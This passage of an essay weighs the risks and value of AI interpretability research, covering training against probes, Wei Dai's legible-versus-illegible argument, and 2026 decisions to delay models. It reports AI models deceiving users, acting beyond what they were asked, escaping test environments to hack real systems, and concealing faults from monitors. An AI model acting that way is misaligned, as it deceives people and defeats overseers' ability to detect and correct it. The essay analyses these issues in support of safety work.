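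McGrath's other safeguard is to avoid blocking what helps the model fit its training data. His example is a text in which arithmetic problems are solved in pirate-speak. If developers simply delete the pirate direction from each update, the model learns another way to represent the style, because that still helps it predict the text. He wants methods that give the model an acceptable alternative to learn. Similarly, Nanda argues that a safeguard has to be very strong if getting round it is the only way to do well at a task, but can be much weaker if another solution is almost as easy to learn.

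Others defend the research by arguing that companies will use these methods anyway. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* (2026), Goodfire's technology chief Dan Balsam is fairly optimistic about monitoring but thinks developers will have to control what models learn during training. He also believes some training techniques are risky enough to avoid. In February, Nanda wrote that the largest companies would probably hold off for a while because adding internal signals to their training systems would be very inconvenient. One commenter thought the work would take a few days at most. Another predicted that companies would adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it caused concealment.

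That last prediction is a good reason to publish failures, since companies have little incentive to look for them in a method that improves their products. It is a weaker reason to perfect the method, because a cheaper and more effective reward would make companies more likely to adopt it, whether or not there was enough evidence on concealment.

### An experiment that could show whether detection survives

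The decisive experiment needs a fault that people can recognise without using the model's internals. Cheating on programming tasks would be suitable, because researchers can run each program on new inputs to check whether it works. Before training starts, they should set aside several detectors of different kinds and use none of them to choose the training method.

They could then train copies of one model on the same tasks with four kinds of reward:

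1. One that uses no internal signal.
2. One that includes a fixed probe's reading of a frozen copy.
3. One that includes a fixed probe's reading of the model's own activations.
4. One that includes the same reading from a probe they regularly retrain.

Researchers should measure how much each copy of the model actually cheats, and how much of that cheating each reserved detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. They should do this at several points in training, including well after the reward stops improving. They should also train a fresh probe on every finished copy to answer Nanda's question of whether the information has merely moved.

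Detection still works if less cheating goes undetected and the reserved detectors catch about as large a share of the cheating that remains. If only the original probe fails, developers can replace it. If the fresh probe and the reserved detectors also fail, the training has damaged the independent check, even if the model cheats less often than before. The first group matters because ordinary training may also change how easy a model is to interpret.

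Goodfire's work on Gemma contains parts of this experiment, but it tested hallucinations, stopped after 360 updates and used monitoring probes that resembled the reward probes. A version that tested for cheating would come closer to the danger that worries safety researchers. It would still fall short of that danger, because researchers can check whether a program works but have no comparable way to check whether a model is waiting for a chance to seize power.

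## Could making AI easier to trust bring forward dangerous deployments?

A company that can't tell whether a model is waiting for a chance to seize power will probably decide whether to release it based on the faults it can see. Interpretability can help fix those faults. Some people in AI safety worry that this does harm, because a company is more likely to release a dangerous model that has few visible faults.

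### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a short post from that November, sets out the worry in four steps:

1. Company leaders and policymakers can see and understand some safety problems, which Dai calls legible. They are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while such a problem appears unsolved.
2. Other problems are illegible, because they are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders may well deploy an AI while these remain unsolved.
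3. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle and brings forward the deployment of very powerful AI.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may even make one more likely, much as work on capabilities does.

Suppose a company has a powerful model with one fault it can see and one it can't, and will release the model once it fixes the visible fault. Researchers will take 20 months to fix the hidden one. If the visible fault takes 24 months to fix, the company will release the model with neither fault. If interpretability cuts those 24 months to 12, the company will release the model eight months before the hidden fault is fixed.

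Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. If someone showed the company the hidden fault at month 12, it would wait until month 20. But once leaders can see a problem, further work on it may do harm if other problems are still hidden, so Dai advises researchers to be ready to move on.

When readers asked for examples, Dai suggested that the most legible problem at Elon Musk's xAI is probably "wokeness", and that at most other companies it is something like a model helping terrorists build bioweapons. The post gives no examples of illegible problems, because most readers would either not understand one or dismiss it as not a real problem.

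One commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly to it. Dai replied that the usual case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable AI also does harm only if someone deploys it too soon or fails to secure it. This is a fair reply, but the argument also depends on how strongly leaders respond to safety work, which the reply doesn't settle.

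### How a safer system can add risk

An older version of the argument relies on incentives. A company can't make money from a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, so it won't sell one. Research that prevents these accidents makes the robot profitable, and the company can then afford to build a more powerful one. If the more powerful robot fails in similar but worse ways, the earlier research will still help. If it fails in an entirely new way, for example because it has learned to recognise when people are testing it, the research may have done little except help fund the robot's development.

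The people who decide whether to release a system also bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe, so they may accept more risk than the public would. Suppose a company will release any system with less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If safety research cuts a system's risk from 12% to 9%, the company releases it, and the actual danger rises from zero to 9%. Once the system is below the limit, any further cut in risk reduces the actual danger, so research that brought the risk down to 1% would be very valuable.

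Real decisions are less predictable than this, so it helps to use probabilities:

*risk = chance of release × chance of catastrophe if released*

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being released and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if released, so the overall risk is 5%. An interpretability tool then cuts the chance of catastrophe if released to 8%, but the improvement reassures the company's leaders, and the chance of release rises to 70%. The overall risk is now 0.7 × 8%, or 5.6%, which is higher than before even though the system is safer.

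The tool breaks even when

*new chance of release = old chance of release × old danger ÷ new danger*

where "danger" means the chance of catastrophe if released. Here that gives 50% × 10 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. The tool reduces risk if the chance of release stays below that figure and adds risk if it goes above.

The argument that safety work can backfire fails if the company was already likely to release the system. If the chance of release was already 80%, the formula would give a break-even figure of 100%, so the tool could not add risk in this way however much it reassured people.

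The argument also requires much of the danger to be hidden. In Dai's terms, the tool in the example might have solved all the visible problems, which made up two of the ten percentage points of danger, and left eight points hidden. If the visible problems had made up six points, solving them would have cut the danger to 4%, and even a certain release would have carried less risk than the original 5%.

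Experts disagree about how much danger is hidden. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this assumes careful operation and moderate caution are enough. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Solving visible problems is probably good if Amodei is right, even if it hastens release, but Dai's argument is much stronger if Mowshowitz and Lifland are right.

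### If a rival would release a similar system anyway

So far, holding a system back has meant that nobody is exposed to it. But a rival might release something similar in its place:

*risk = q × a + (1 − q) × s × b*

Here *q* is the chance that the company releases its system, and *a* is the danger of that system. *s* is the chance that a rival releases a similar system if the company holds back, and *b* is the danger of the rival's system. Suppose the rival doesn't have the tool, so *b* stays at 10%.

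| Chance that a rival steps in | Risk without the tool | Risk with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 8.6% |

The tool reduces risk when the chance that a rival would deploy instead exceeds 30%, because the company's safer system then often replaces a more dangerous one.

This works only if the company's release prevents the rival's. If the rival will release its system whatever the company does, the company's release only adds a second danger. If the rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the two systems fail independently, the total risk is 14.5% without the tool and about 15.0% with it. This second case doesn't support the conclusion of people who say that "someone else will build it anyway", though it is often the case they have in mind.

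Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause training at specific danger thresholds. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's reasoning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) put rough numbers on whether Anthropic should stop alone. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. The risk is 20% if Anthropic goes ahead and 40% if a rival does, so stopping reduces the total risk only if the chance that a rival goes ahead is below one half.

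Each company can assume that it is the careful one when it makes this calculation. If they all do, they all go ahead, and at least some of them are wrong to think they are safer than the rest.

### False assurance

In Dai's first step, leaders wait while a problem *appears* unsolved, so a tool that wrongly makes it appear solved would also let the release go ahead. This is a particular danger with deception because current internal tools often miss it.

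Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models a company trains are deceptive, and the company releases a model only if it thinks the chance of deception is below 5%. Without a test, that chance is 20%, so the company releases none. It then starts using an internal test that catches half of the deceptive models and raises no false alarms. Of the 900 models that pass, 100 are deceptive, or about 11%, so a well-informed company would still release none.

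But suppose its leaders believe that the test catches 95% of deceptive models. They would expect only about 1% of the models that pass to be deceptive, so they would release all 900, including 100 deceptive ones. The test did provide evidence, since a model that passed had an 11% chance of being deceptive, down from 20%. The harm came from the leaders overestimating how many deceptive models the test catches.

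That mistake would be easy to make. Researchers can measure how often a test catches deception only on models they know to be deceptive, usually because they planted the deception themselves. A model that became deceptive by itself might be much harder to catch. Researchers also understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, as Amodei has acknowledged (cited in Olson, 2026, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*).

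A company could partly protect itself with a rule that interpretability evidence may stop a release but never justify one. Under this rule, interpretability tools should only delay releases, but executives who had just seen a clean result would find it hard to ignore when weighing the other evidence.

### Did leaders hold back in 2026?

Dai's first premise is about how leaders behave, and several decisions in 2026 help to test it. In the clearest case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

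*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the cancelled model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. This is good evidence that leaders will hold back a commercially attractive model when they can see that it deceives people.

It is much less clear that interpretability played a part. People can find both of the faults Jain described by watching what a model does. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published a month after the September decision, lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring system, followed by a model that reviews activity and by AI agents that investigate it. But this doesn't show that probes influenced the decision.

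OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also depended on people noticing that it deceived them, and the company might have released a model that deceived people more skillfully. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. With any successor, outsiders need to know whether OpenAI has removed the deception or only the signs that led it to hold back the earlier model.

Anthropic made several decisions that press reports sometimes treat as one. The first concerned training. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure its weights better (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improve its alignment. He says no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

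Two others concerned finished models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

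These decisions fit Dai's premise, because misuse and stolen weights are problems any executive can understand. Amodei's stated reasons don't show that a discovery inside a model led to any of the decisions. He does say that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it, but that is a general view about risk.

The release pause also shows how interpretability could bring deployments forward. In his statement, Amodei doesn't say how Anthropic's misuse classifiers work, but probes are one common way to build them. If a researcher invented a much better misuse probe and Anthropic adopted it, the pause might end sooner. The models would be harder to misuse, but any hidden faults in them would reach the public earlier.

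Something similar had already happened that spring. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei, defending his company's record, said it had held back its Mythos model for four months. A Chinese report on the same statement, 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), gives the clearest timeline. Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February, but its safeguards against hacking weren't ready, so it gave access only to a few partners, who used the model to test and strengthen cyber defences. Anthropic opened the model to the public in June, when the safeguards were ready.

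In that case, leaders held the model back because of a visible problem and released it once they considered the problem solved, as Dai predicts. The delay also helped by giving defenders a head start. But nobody has shown that the model had a serious hidden fault that more months would have fixed, so the case is better evidence for Dai's account of how leaders behave than for the claim that their behaviour did harm.

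### How much time does holding back buy?

If companies hold back for only a short time, solving a visible problem can't bring a release forward by much. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland considers the training delay less significant. His group's model of AI progress suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

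Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a trick. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, a change that would be hard to fake.

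Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors don't always punish a company for waiting. If waiting hurts a company less than its leaders think, they may be willing to do more of it, and safety work that shortens the wait would then matter more.

A model can also do harm before its release. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that a catastrophe could begin during testing or even training. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, got out of internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Shelving a model protects the public less if staff keep using it internally, so the relevant decision is often whether to use the model at all. In this respect, Anthropic's limit on internal use is more reassuring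 than a delay to a public launch.

### Companies that deploy anyway

Many of Dai's critics reject the first premise. One calls it the "halt assumption" and notes that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expects competition to lead companies to deploy a system even if someone clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

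Exposing a problem through interpretability doesn't always stop a release. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 even after steering had exposed bad behaviour that its usual tests missed. That may have been reasonable, since the misbehaviour of a 2025 model was unlikely to be catastrophic.

If companies nearly always deploy, as the critics claim, that is a good argument for safety research. When the chance of release is already 90%, reassurance can raise it by at most ten percentage points, so in the earlier example the tool would cut the risk from 9% to 8% or less. A high chance of release also weakens Dai's preferred alternative, because showing leaders a hidden problem does little good if they ignore it.

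Dai replied to one critic that if companies deploy despite many legible problems, the argument applies only to the problems that are likely to stop a deployment. Another commenter gave the example of Anthropic's model specification, the document that describes how its models should behave. Anthropic would be very unlikely to slow down because this document was mediocre, so a researcher who improves it makes the models safer without bringing their deployment forward.

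The 2026 decisions suggest that misuse, weak security and obvious deception can stop a deployment. Ordinary hallucinations don't seem to be enough, since companies have released many models that hallucinate. So using a model's internal features to reduce hallucinations is unlikely to hasten its general release, although it may lead a hospital or law firm to use the model sooner.

New laws could lengthen the list. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants to slow AI down by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law would make companies much less likely to deploy models despite visible problems. It would also make Dai's first premise truer, because release would depend on safety evidence and a rival under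 the same law couldn't simply deploy instead. But false assurance would do more damage, since one flawed test could clear unsafe models from every company at once.

### Solving problems and revealing them

Dai's argument doesn't condemn interpretability as a whole, because the field both solves problems that leaders can see and reveals ones they can't.

| Use of interpretability | Can leaders see the problem beforehand? | Likely effect on deployment |
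|---|---|---|
| Probes that detect misuse | Yes | Earlier |
| Explanations of credit decisions | Yes | Earlier |
| Training against hallucinations | Yes | Little effect on release, but wider use |
| Finding out that a model recognises tests | Often not | Later, if leaders act on it |
| Tracing faults to training data | Often not | Later when researchers find a fault, earlier once they repair it |
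| Audits for deception | Only if the model deceives clumsily | Later if the audit finds something, earlier if it doesn't |

A tool that reveals a problem can reduce risk without making the system safer. In the example with a 10% danger, a discovery that lowered the chance of release from 50% to 30% would cut the total risk from 5% to 3%. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra gives some reason to think leaders would respond this way. The company acted on deception it could see, so it would probably take convincing evidence of hidden deception seriously too.

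The evidence has to convince the right people, though. A problem that is obvious to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a chief executive, and one that is obvious to both may mean nothing to a legislator. Dai acknowledges that his two categories simplify a spectrum. One commenter argued that when people only partly understand a problem, working on it is a good way to help them understand it better. Another noted that if attempts to protect models from attack keep failing, those failures support a more cautious policy.

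Dai also suggests that the most important illegible problem may be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't base decisions only on the problems they can see. Interpretability is unusually well suited to showing leaders this. For example, the result on Sonnet 4.5 gave Anthropic a general reason to distrust a perfect score on its own tests.

Revealing problems and solving them are hard to separate in practice. Dai considers a reply based on the views of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. The reply is that researchers may have to solve legible problems, such as aligning current models, to build the knowledge and skills they need for less legible ones, such as aligning much more powerful systems. Dai would want to examine how strong that dependence is, and would ask Christiano whether there are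 even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

The reply seems fairly strong for interpretability. Researchers need known faults to test their tools on, and a method that can't find a planted fault is unlikely to find an unknown one. One of Dai's critics makes the related argument that the best time to work on a dangerous problem may be just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can produce the problem in the laboratory and test solutions. Leaders will probably be able to see the problem by then too, so avoiding legible problems could mean abandoning them just as they become solvable.

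But the reply justifies work on visible problems only as far as it is needed to solve hidden ones. Once a misuse probe is good enough for researchers to learn how probes fail, making it more efficient mostly helps the company deploy its model. That work may still be worthwhile, since misuse can itself cause terrible harm, but it can't count as preparation for finding hidden deception.

### Could commercial value keep models interpretable?

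The commercial value of interpretability might also reduce risk in the long run. AI companies could find a design that works better than today's but is much harder to understand. If customers pay more for systems they can monitor and explain, companies will have a reason to reject that design, or at least to develop interpretability tools for it before they switch. They will also have a reason to keep their interpretability teams when money is short.

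Amodei describes market-like forces of this kind in his November essay. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. He wants to use these forces to spread good practices through the industry, a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top".

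Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much the practice matters. He also objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence while also encouraging them to be responsible. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, because being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field.

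The protection would also disappear if an opaque design had a large enough advantage. Suppose a company earns $105 million from an interpretable model that costs $70 million to run, for a profit of $35 million. An opaque model would earn only $100 million because some customers would leave, but it would cost 30% less to run, or $49 million, for a profit of $51 million. Customers would have to value interpretability more than four times as much to change the company's decision.

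Customers would protect only the kinds of interpretability they use. A bank will complain if a new design makes its fraud monitor unreliable, but not if the design makes deception by the model impossible to detect.

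## Would interpretability research get done without safety-motivated researchers?

Customers who rely on a fraud monitor will pay someone to build it, whether or not that person is worried about AI catastrophes. So someone who goes into interpretability to make AI safer may do work that a company would have paid for anyway. This changes what one more researcher contributes, though it doesn't make the field less valuable.

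### Why a valuable field may not need another person

The first people in a field can choose the most promising projects, and later arrivals often find that somebody is already working on the best ideas. A simple way to model this is to let the field's total value grow with the logarithm of its size:

*total value = I × ln n*

Here *I* is the field's importance and *n* is the number of people in it. Each doubling of the field adds the same amount, so growing from 100 people to 200 achieves only as much as growing from 10 to 20 did. One more person adds about

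*marginal value = I / n*

Suppose, using invented figures, that interpretability is five times as important as some smaller field and has 200 researchers to the smaller field's 20. The next person adds 5/200, or 0.025, in interpretability and 1/20, or 0.05, in the smaller field. A newcomer therefore does twice as much good in the smaller field, even though interpretability's total value is almost nine times as great.

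The gap widens if someone else would have taken the job. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a company would otherwise have filled the interpretability post with an equally good researcher. The newcomer then makes a difference in only 40% of cases, and the expected contribution falls to 0.4 × 0.025, or 0.01.

That figure leaves out what the other candidate does next. If half of the candidates who lose a post this way join the smaller field, the newcomer has indirectly added 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.015, which brings the total back up to 0.025. If they work on capabilities instead, the newcomer may have added risk. Hardly anyone tracks where these candidates go, so the discount for replacement is one of the least certain parts of any such estimate.

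### Counting the people

Two counts from 2025 show how interpretability compares with other kinds of safety research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 68 active organisations doing technical work on AI safety and estimates they had 620 full-time staff. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives a rough range for the number of people working on each line of research, and its 14 ranges for kinds of interpretability add up to between 384 and 934.

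| Research area | Growth analysis | Arb Research |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 384–934 |
| AI control | 11 | 5–50 |
| Monitoring the chain of thought | 4 | 10–100 |

AI control is the attempt to get useful work out of models that may be trying to sabotage it. By the first count, interpretability would have to be about 11 times as important as AI control for one more researcher to do as much good in interpretability as in control, even before discounting for work that others would have done anyway. Arb Research's ranges are so wide that the multiple could be anything from 8 to nearly 190.

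Both counts are crude. The growth analysis gives each organisation a single label, so it puts all 40 people it counts at Anthropic under interpretability and none of the 30 it counts at Google DeepMind, even though DeepMind has a well-known interpretability team. One commenter objected that the analysis misses many academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, and its categories overlap, so the sum may count some people twice.

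The categories also obscure how much the fields depend on each other. A probe that monitors an untrusted model for signs of sabotage belongs to both interpretability and AI control. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a project called "white box control", which Arb Research lists under interpretability, and someone who joins it isn't clearly choosing the crowded field over the neglected one.

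Published papers show a similar imbalance. A language model identified more than 2,300 safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. About 28% were on interpretability, and only nine papers were on AI control. The difference is real, but conference papers exaggerate it because much of the work on control appears in reports and blog posts.

### Who pays?

Interpretability research grew quickly even though little grant money has been traced to it. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a survey of the field's funding and publications up to June 2026, counts 69 interpretability papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025. Over the same years, it traces only about $1.04 million in individual grants to interpretability, compared with $96.7 million for evaluations of what models can do and how they behave. A donor who looked only at the grants might conclude that interpretability was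 badly neglected.

A better explanation is that the money comes from elsewhere. Of the 122 people in the growth analysis, 69 worked at Anthropic or Goodfire, and a company's payroll doesn't appear in a list of grants. The list also gives no specific research direction for about $84 million of its grants. Donors have been interested in interpretability. Open Philanthropy (2025), then the largest private funder of AI safety, invited proposals in 21 research areas, several of which were kinds of interpretability, including monitoring activations and finding features.

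Investors have put far more money into interpretability than donors have. *A genealogy of AI safety* records $50 million of venture capital for Goodfire, nearly 50 times the interpretability grants it could trace. Investors expect a return, so their money funds different work than grants do, but both can pay researchers' salaries.

In November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Much about the talks remained open, according to *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd* (Seyfferth, 2026), an account of the story in the German magazine Dr. Web. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* says the talks concerned a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

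The $5 billion price discussed in the talks is 100 times the $50 million of venture capital that the survey records for Goodfire. Goodfire had about 29 staff in September 2025, and even if it had grown to 100 by the time of the talks, the price would have been $50 million per person. Part of that would pay for software and customers, and a price under discussion is not research spending. Still, a company willing to consider that price can presumably afford to hire interpretability researchers who have no interest in AI safety.

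### Nanda's view of his own field

Nanda, who has probably done as much as anyone to bring people into mechanistic interpretability, thinks it is too popular compared with other alignment research. He gave his reasons in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He called the field "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so interesting that clever people work on it whether or not it is the best use of their time. The idea of understanding an alien mind is romantic. Newcomers also have better teaching materials than in newer safety fields, including Nanda's own guides, and need less computing power to start than in most machine-learning research.

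These reasons have little to do with how many people the problem needs. They would draw people into the field just as strongly if interpretability did nothing for safety. That makes Nanda's diagnosis fairly convincing, especially coming from someone whose own team would benefit from more recruits.

He still thinks the field needs people, because AI safety as a whole gets far too little investment for its importance and some people are much better suited to mechanistic interpretability than to other safety work.

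The first of these points depends on what the researcher would otherwise have done. In the example above, adding 0.01 is a poor result for someone who could have added 0.05 in a smaller safety field, but a gain for someone who would have left AI safety for a job in advertising.

The second point can matter more than the size of the field. Suppose a researcher is *f* times as productive as the person who would otherwise have had the post, and *p* is the chance that somebody would have filled it. The researcher's contribution is then

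*(I / n) × (f − p)*

because the world loses only what the replacement would have done. An average researcher, with *f* equal to 1, adds 0.025 × 0.4, or 0.01, as before. A researcher who is three times as productive adds 0.025 × 2.4, or 0.06, which is more than the 0.05 an average person adds in the smaller field. The break-even point is 2.6 times. Differences of that size between researchers are common enough that a general rule against joining a crowded field would misdirect some of the best people.

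The rule works least well for senior researchers, because it counts everyone equally regardless of experience. People who hire for AI safety organisations say they have plenty of promising juniors and too few experienced people to supervise them. Another junior may therefore add less than *I / n*, since they compete for a mentor's time. Another mentor may add much more by making several juniors productive. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, can take someone from no experience to a conference paper in a few months, but only if a mentor is free.

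Some critics doubt that aptitude should decide whether someone works on interpretability. They argue that a funder with limited money should compare an hour of interpretability with an hour of other safety research, and that people who could do good conceptual work should do that instead. Others reply that people do poor research on problems that don't excite them, and that conceptual work gives them little sign of whether they are making progress. Both sides have a point, and the practical answer is probably to try other work before deciding. Nanda suggests that beginners start with two-week projects and feel free to abandon them. A few such projects in different fields would show someone more about their aptitude than knowing how many researchers each field has.

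### Rockets and neural networks

Some people think the field is popular for a less innocent reason. The 2024 post *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* compares the field to the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. The post notes that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The scientists could believe they were working on a great adventure while the government paid for something it also needed for war.

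The author suspects that interpretability works in a similar way. Even a partial understanding of their models could let AI companies find and fix inefficiencies. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to steer idealistic people towards safety work that is also useful for capabilities, and those people may prefer to believe that they are saving the world rather than building tools for better products. Training programmes add to this by preparing people for well-paid, prestigious jobs, which are easy to mistake for important ones.

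The post advises researchers to work backwards from a way AI might go well and see which tasks it requires. It also advises them to ask who will cite their work, because almost anyone can think of a story in which their work does good. Its example of an unwelcome citation comes from Hyena, an architecture whose designers tested it on tasks from interpretability research.

The historical argument is weaker than the advice drawn from it. One commenter pointed out that rockets took less than half of the Apollo budget, that a similar amount was spent on spacecraft with little use in a nuclear war, and that NASA often adapted existing military rockets, so much of the technology went from the military to NASA. Another thought Apollo was mainly meant to impress neutral countries with the American system. The author replied that NASA would probably have had a far smaller budget without the overlap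 with national security, which may be true but is a much weaker claim.

The same distinction matters for interpretability. A government or company can use research that it funded for another reason or didn't fund at all. People who design model architectures have cited work on induction heads, which shows that interpretability has a commercial use, but not why anyone funded the research.

### Simpler explanations

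Several readers thought the field could be popular even without commercial pressure. One said interpretability attracts people because they can choose a well-defined project, make progress and find out quickly whether they were right, whereas work on the hardest parts of alignment is often miserable. This reader doubted that interpretability had made any major difference to capabilities yet, and thought its lack of commercial use so far might even have made funders less willing to support it.

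Another reader, who had talked to many newcomers, said that interpretability is easier to explain to an academic than most alignment research and sounds less strange. Both accounts fit Nanda's. They are hardly a defence of the field, though, because researchers who innocently choose a topic for its ease may still be working on the wrong one.

A third explanation was career capital, the skills and credentials that help someone get later jobs. People who learn mechanistic interpretability also learn to train and analyse neural networks, which makes them employable as ordinary machine-learning engineers. Companies know how to judge such work when they hire. A researcher in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, has fewer employers to choose from. Another commenter wondered whether people who already had machine-learning experience were instead choosing the kind of safety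 research in which they could use it.

These explanations imply different estimates of how much a newcomer adds. If people come because the problems are tractable, a job that one safety-motivated researcher turns down will probably go to another, and much the same work will get done. If they come for career capital, some will leave. Suppose a programme trains ten interpretability researchers and three later join teams that make models more capable. Funders should count those three against the programme, even if nobody uses an interpretability paper to build a better model.

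The post's author later agreed that the comments had raised other good explanations, but still held that interpretability is not enough to save the world and could contribute a lot to capabilities.

### Does commercial value drive the funding?

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who works on AI control, gave the most detailed reply about funding. He was sympathetic to a broader version of the charge, and thought that a large share of the safety work at AI companies may exist for commercial reasons and do almost nothing about the risk of an AI takeover. But he was quite sceptical that mechanistic interpretability in particular got much more funding because it was directly useful commercially. He guessed that commercial usefulness accounted for less than half of the funding for company staff who say they work on preventing takeover.

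He also doubted that Anthropic and DeepMind ran interpretability teams to train future capabilities researchers, though he thought this might be one reason for Anthropic's junior hiring. Another commenter was unsure whether interpretability could make money at all, because its methods were so expensive to run on large models.

That was in 2024, the year Goodfire started, and the commercial case has become much stronger since. Google now uses probes in Gemini, Goodfire's monitors are cheap enough that expense is no longer a general objection, and Amodei wants interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage. OpenAI has explored buying Goodfire, and in November 2026 chose it as one of its embedded assessors.

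This doesn't show that Greenblatt was wrong about 2024. Investors sometimes pay a lot for a company with small revenues, and the price OpenAI considered may reflect hopes about what interpretability will do. OpenAI's interest also grew while its staff were trying to explain a series of security breaches, and a company in that position wants both safer models and a better product. But someone choosing a job today needs to know what companies will pay for from now on. Companies now seem likely to fill a monitoring or debugging post even if that person doesn't take it, so 60% may be too low for those parts of the field.

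### Would companies have started without them?

Companies now fund interpretability research, but the field may exist only because safety-motivated researchers built it. If profit alone had been enough, companies with similar products should have invested in interpretability to a similar extent, and they didn't. Arb Research lists interpretability teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none at xAI or Meta. In a rough comparison, other researchers cite interpretability papers from Anthropic and DeepMind more often than OpenAI's, and cite all three companies far more often than any others. This order is close to how the companies rank on safety in general.

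The comparison is imperfect because a company can study its models without publishing anything, and a company that cares about safety may differ from its rivals in many other ways. It is still better evidence than guesses about motives, because xAI and Meta could have profited from explaining and debugging their models just as their rivals could. It suggests that safety-motivated researchers made the field develop sooner, perhaps by years.

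Without safety-motivated researchers, the same interpretability research would usually still happen, but later. How much the delay matters depends on the tool. Having a misuse monitor 18 months earlier prevents up to 18 months of misuse. Having a reliable test for deception 18 months earlier could prevent a catastrophe if a dangerous model appears in that time, but might make no difference if none does.

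Estimating replacement one person at a time can also mislead. Each safety-motivated researcher at Anthropic might correctly conclude that the company would replace them if they left. But if they all left for that reason, the company might lose interest in the work, since part of the demand for interpretability comes from the people who do it. The 60% in the example may therefore be fair for one person but far too high for a whole team. A foundation deciding whether to stop funding interpretability everywhere should use a lower figure than a student choosing between two jobs.

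### Deception and the work customers don't ask for

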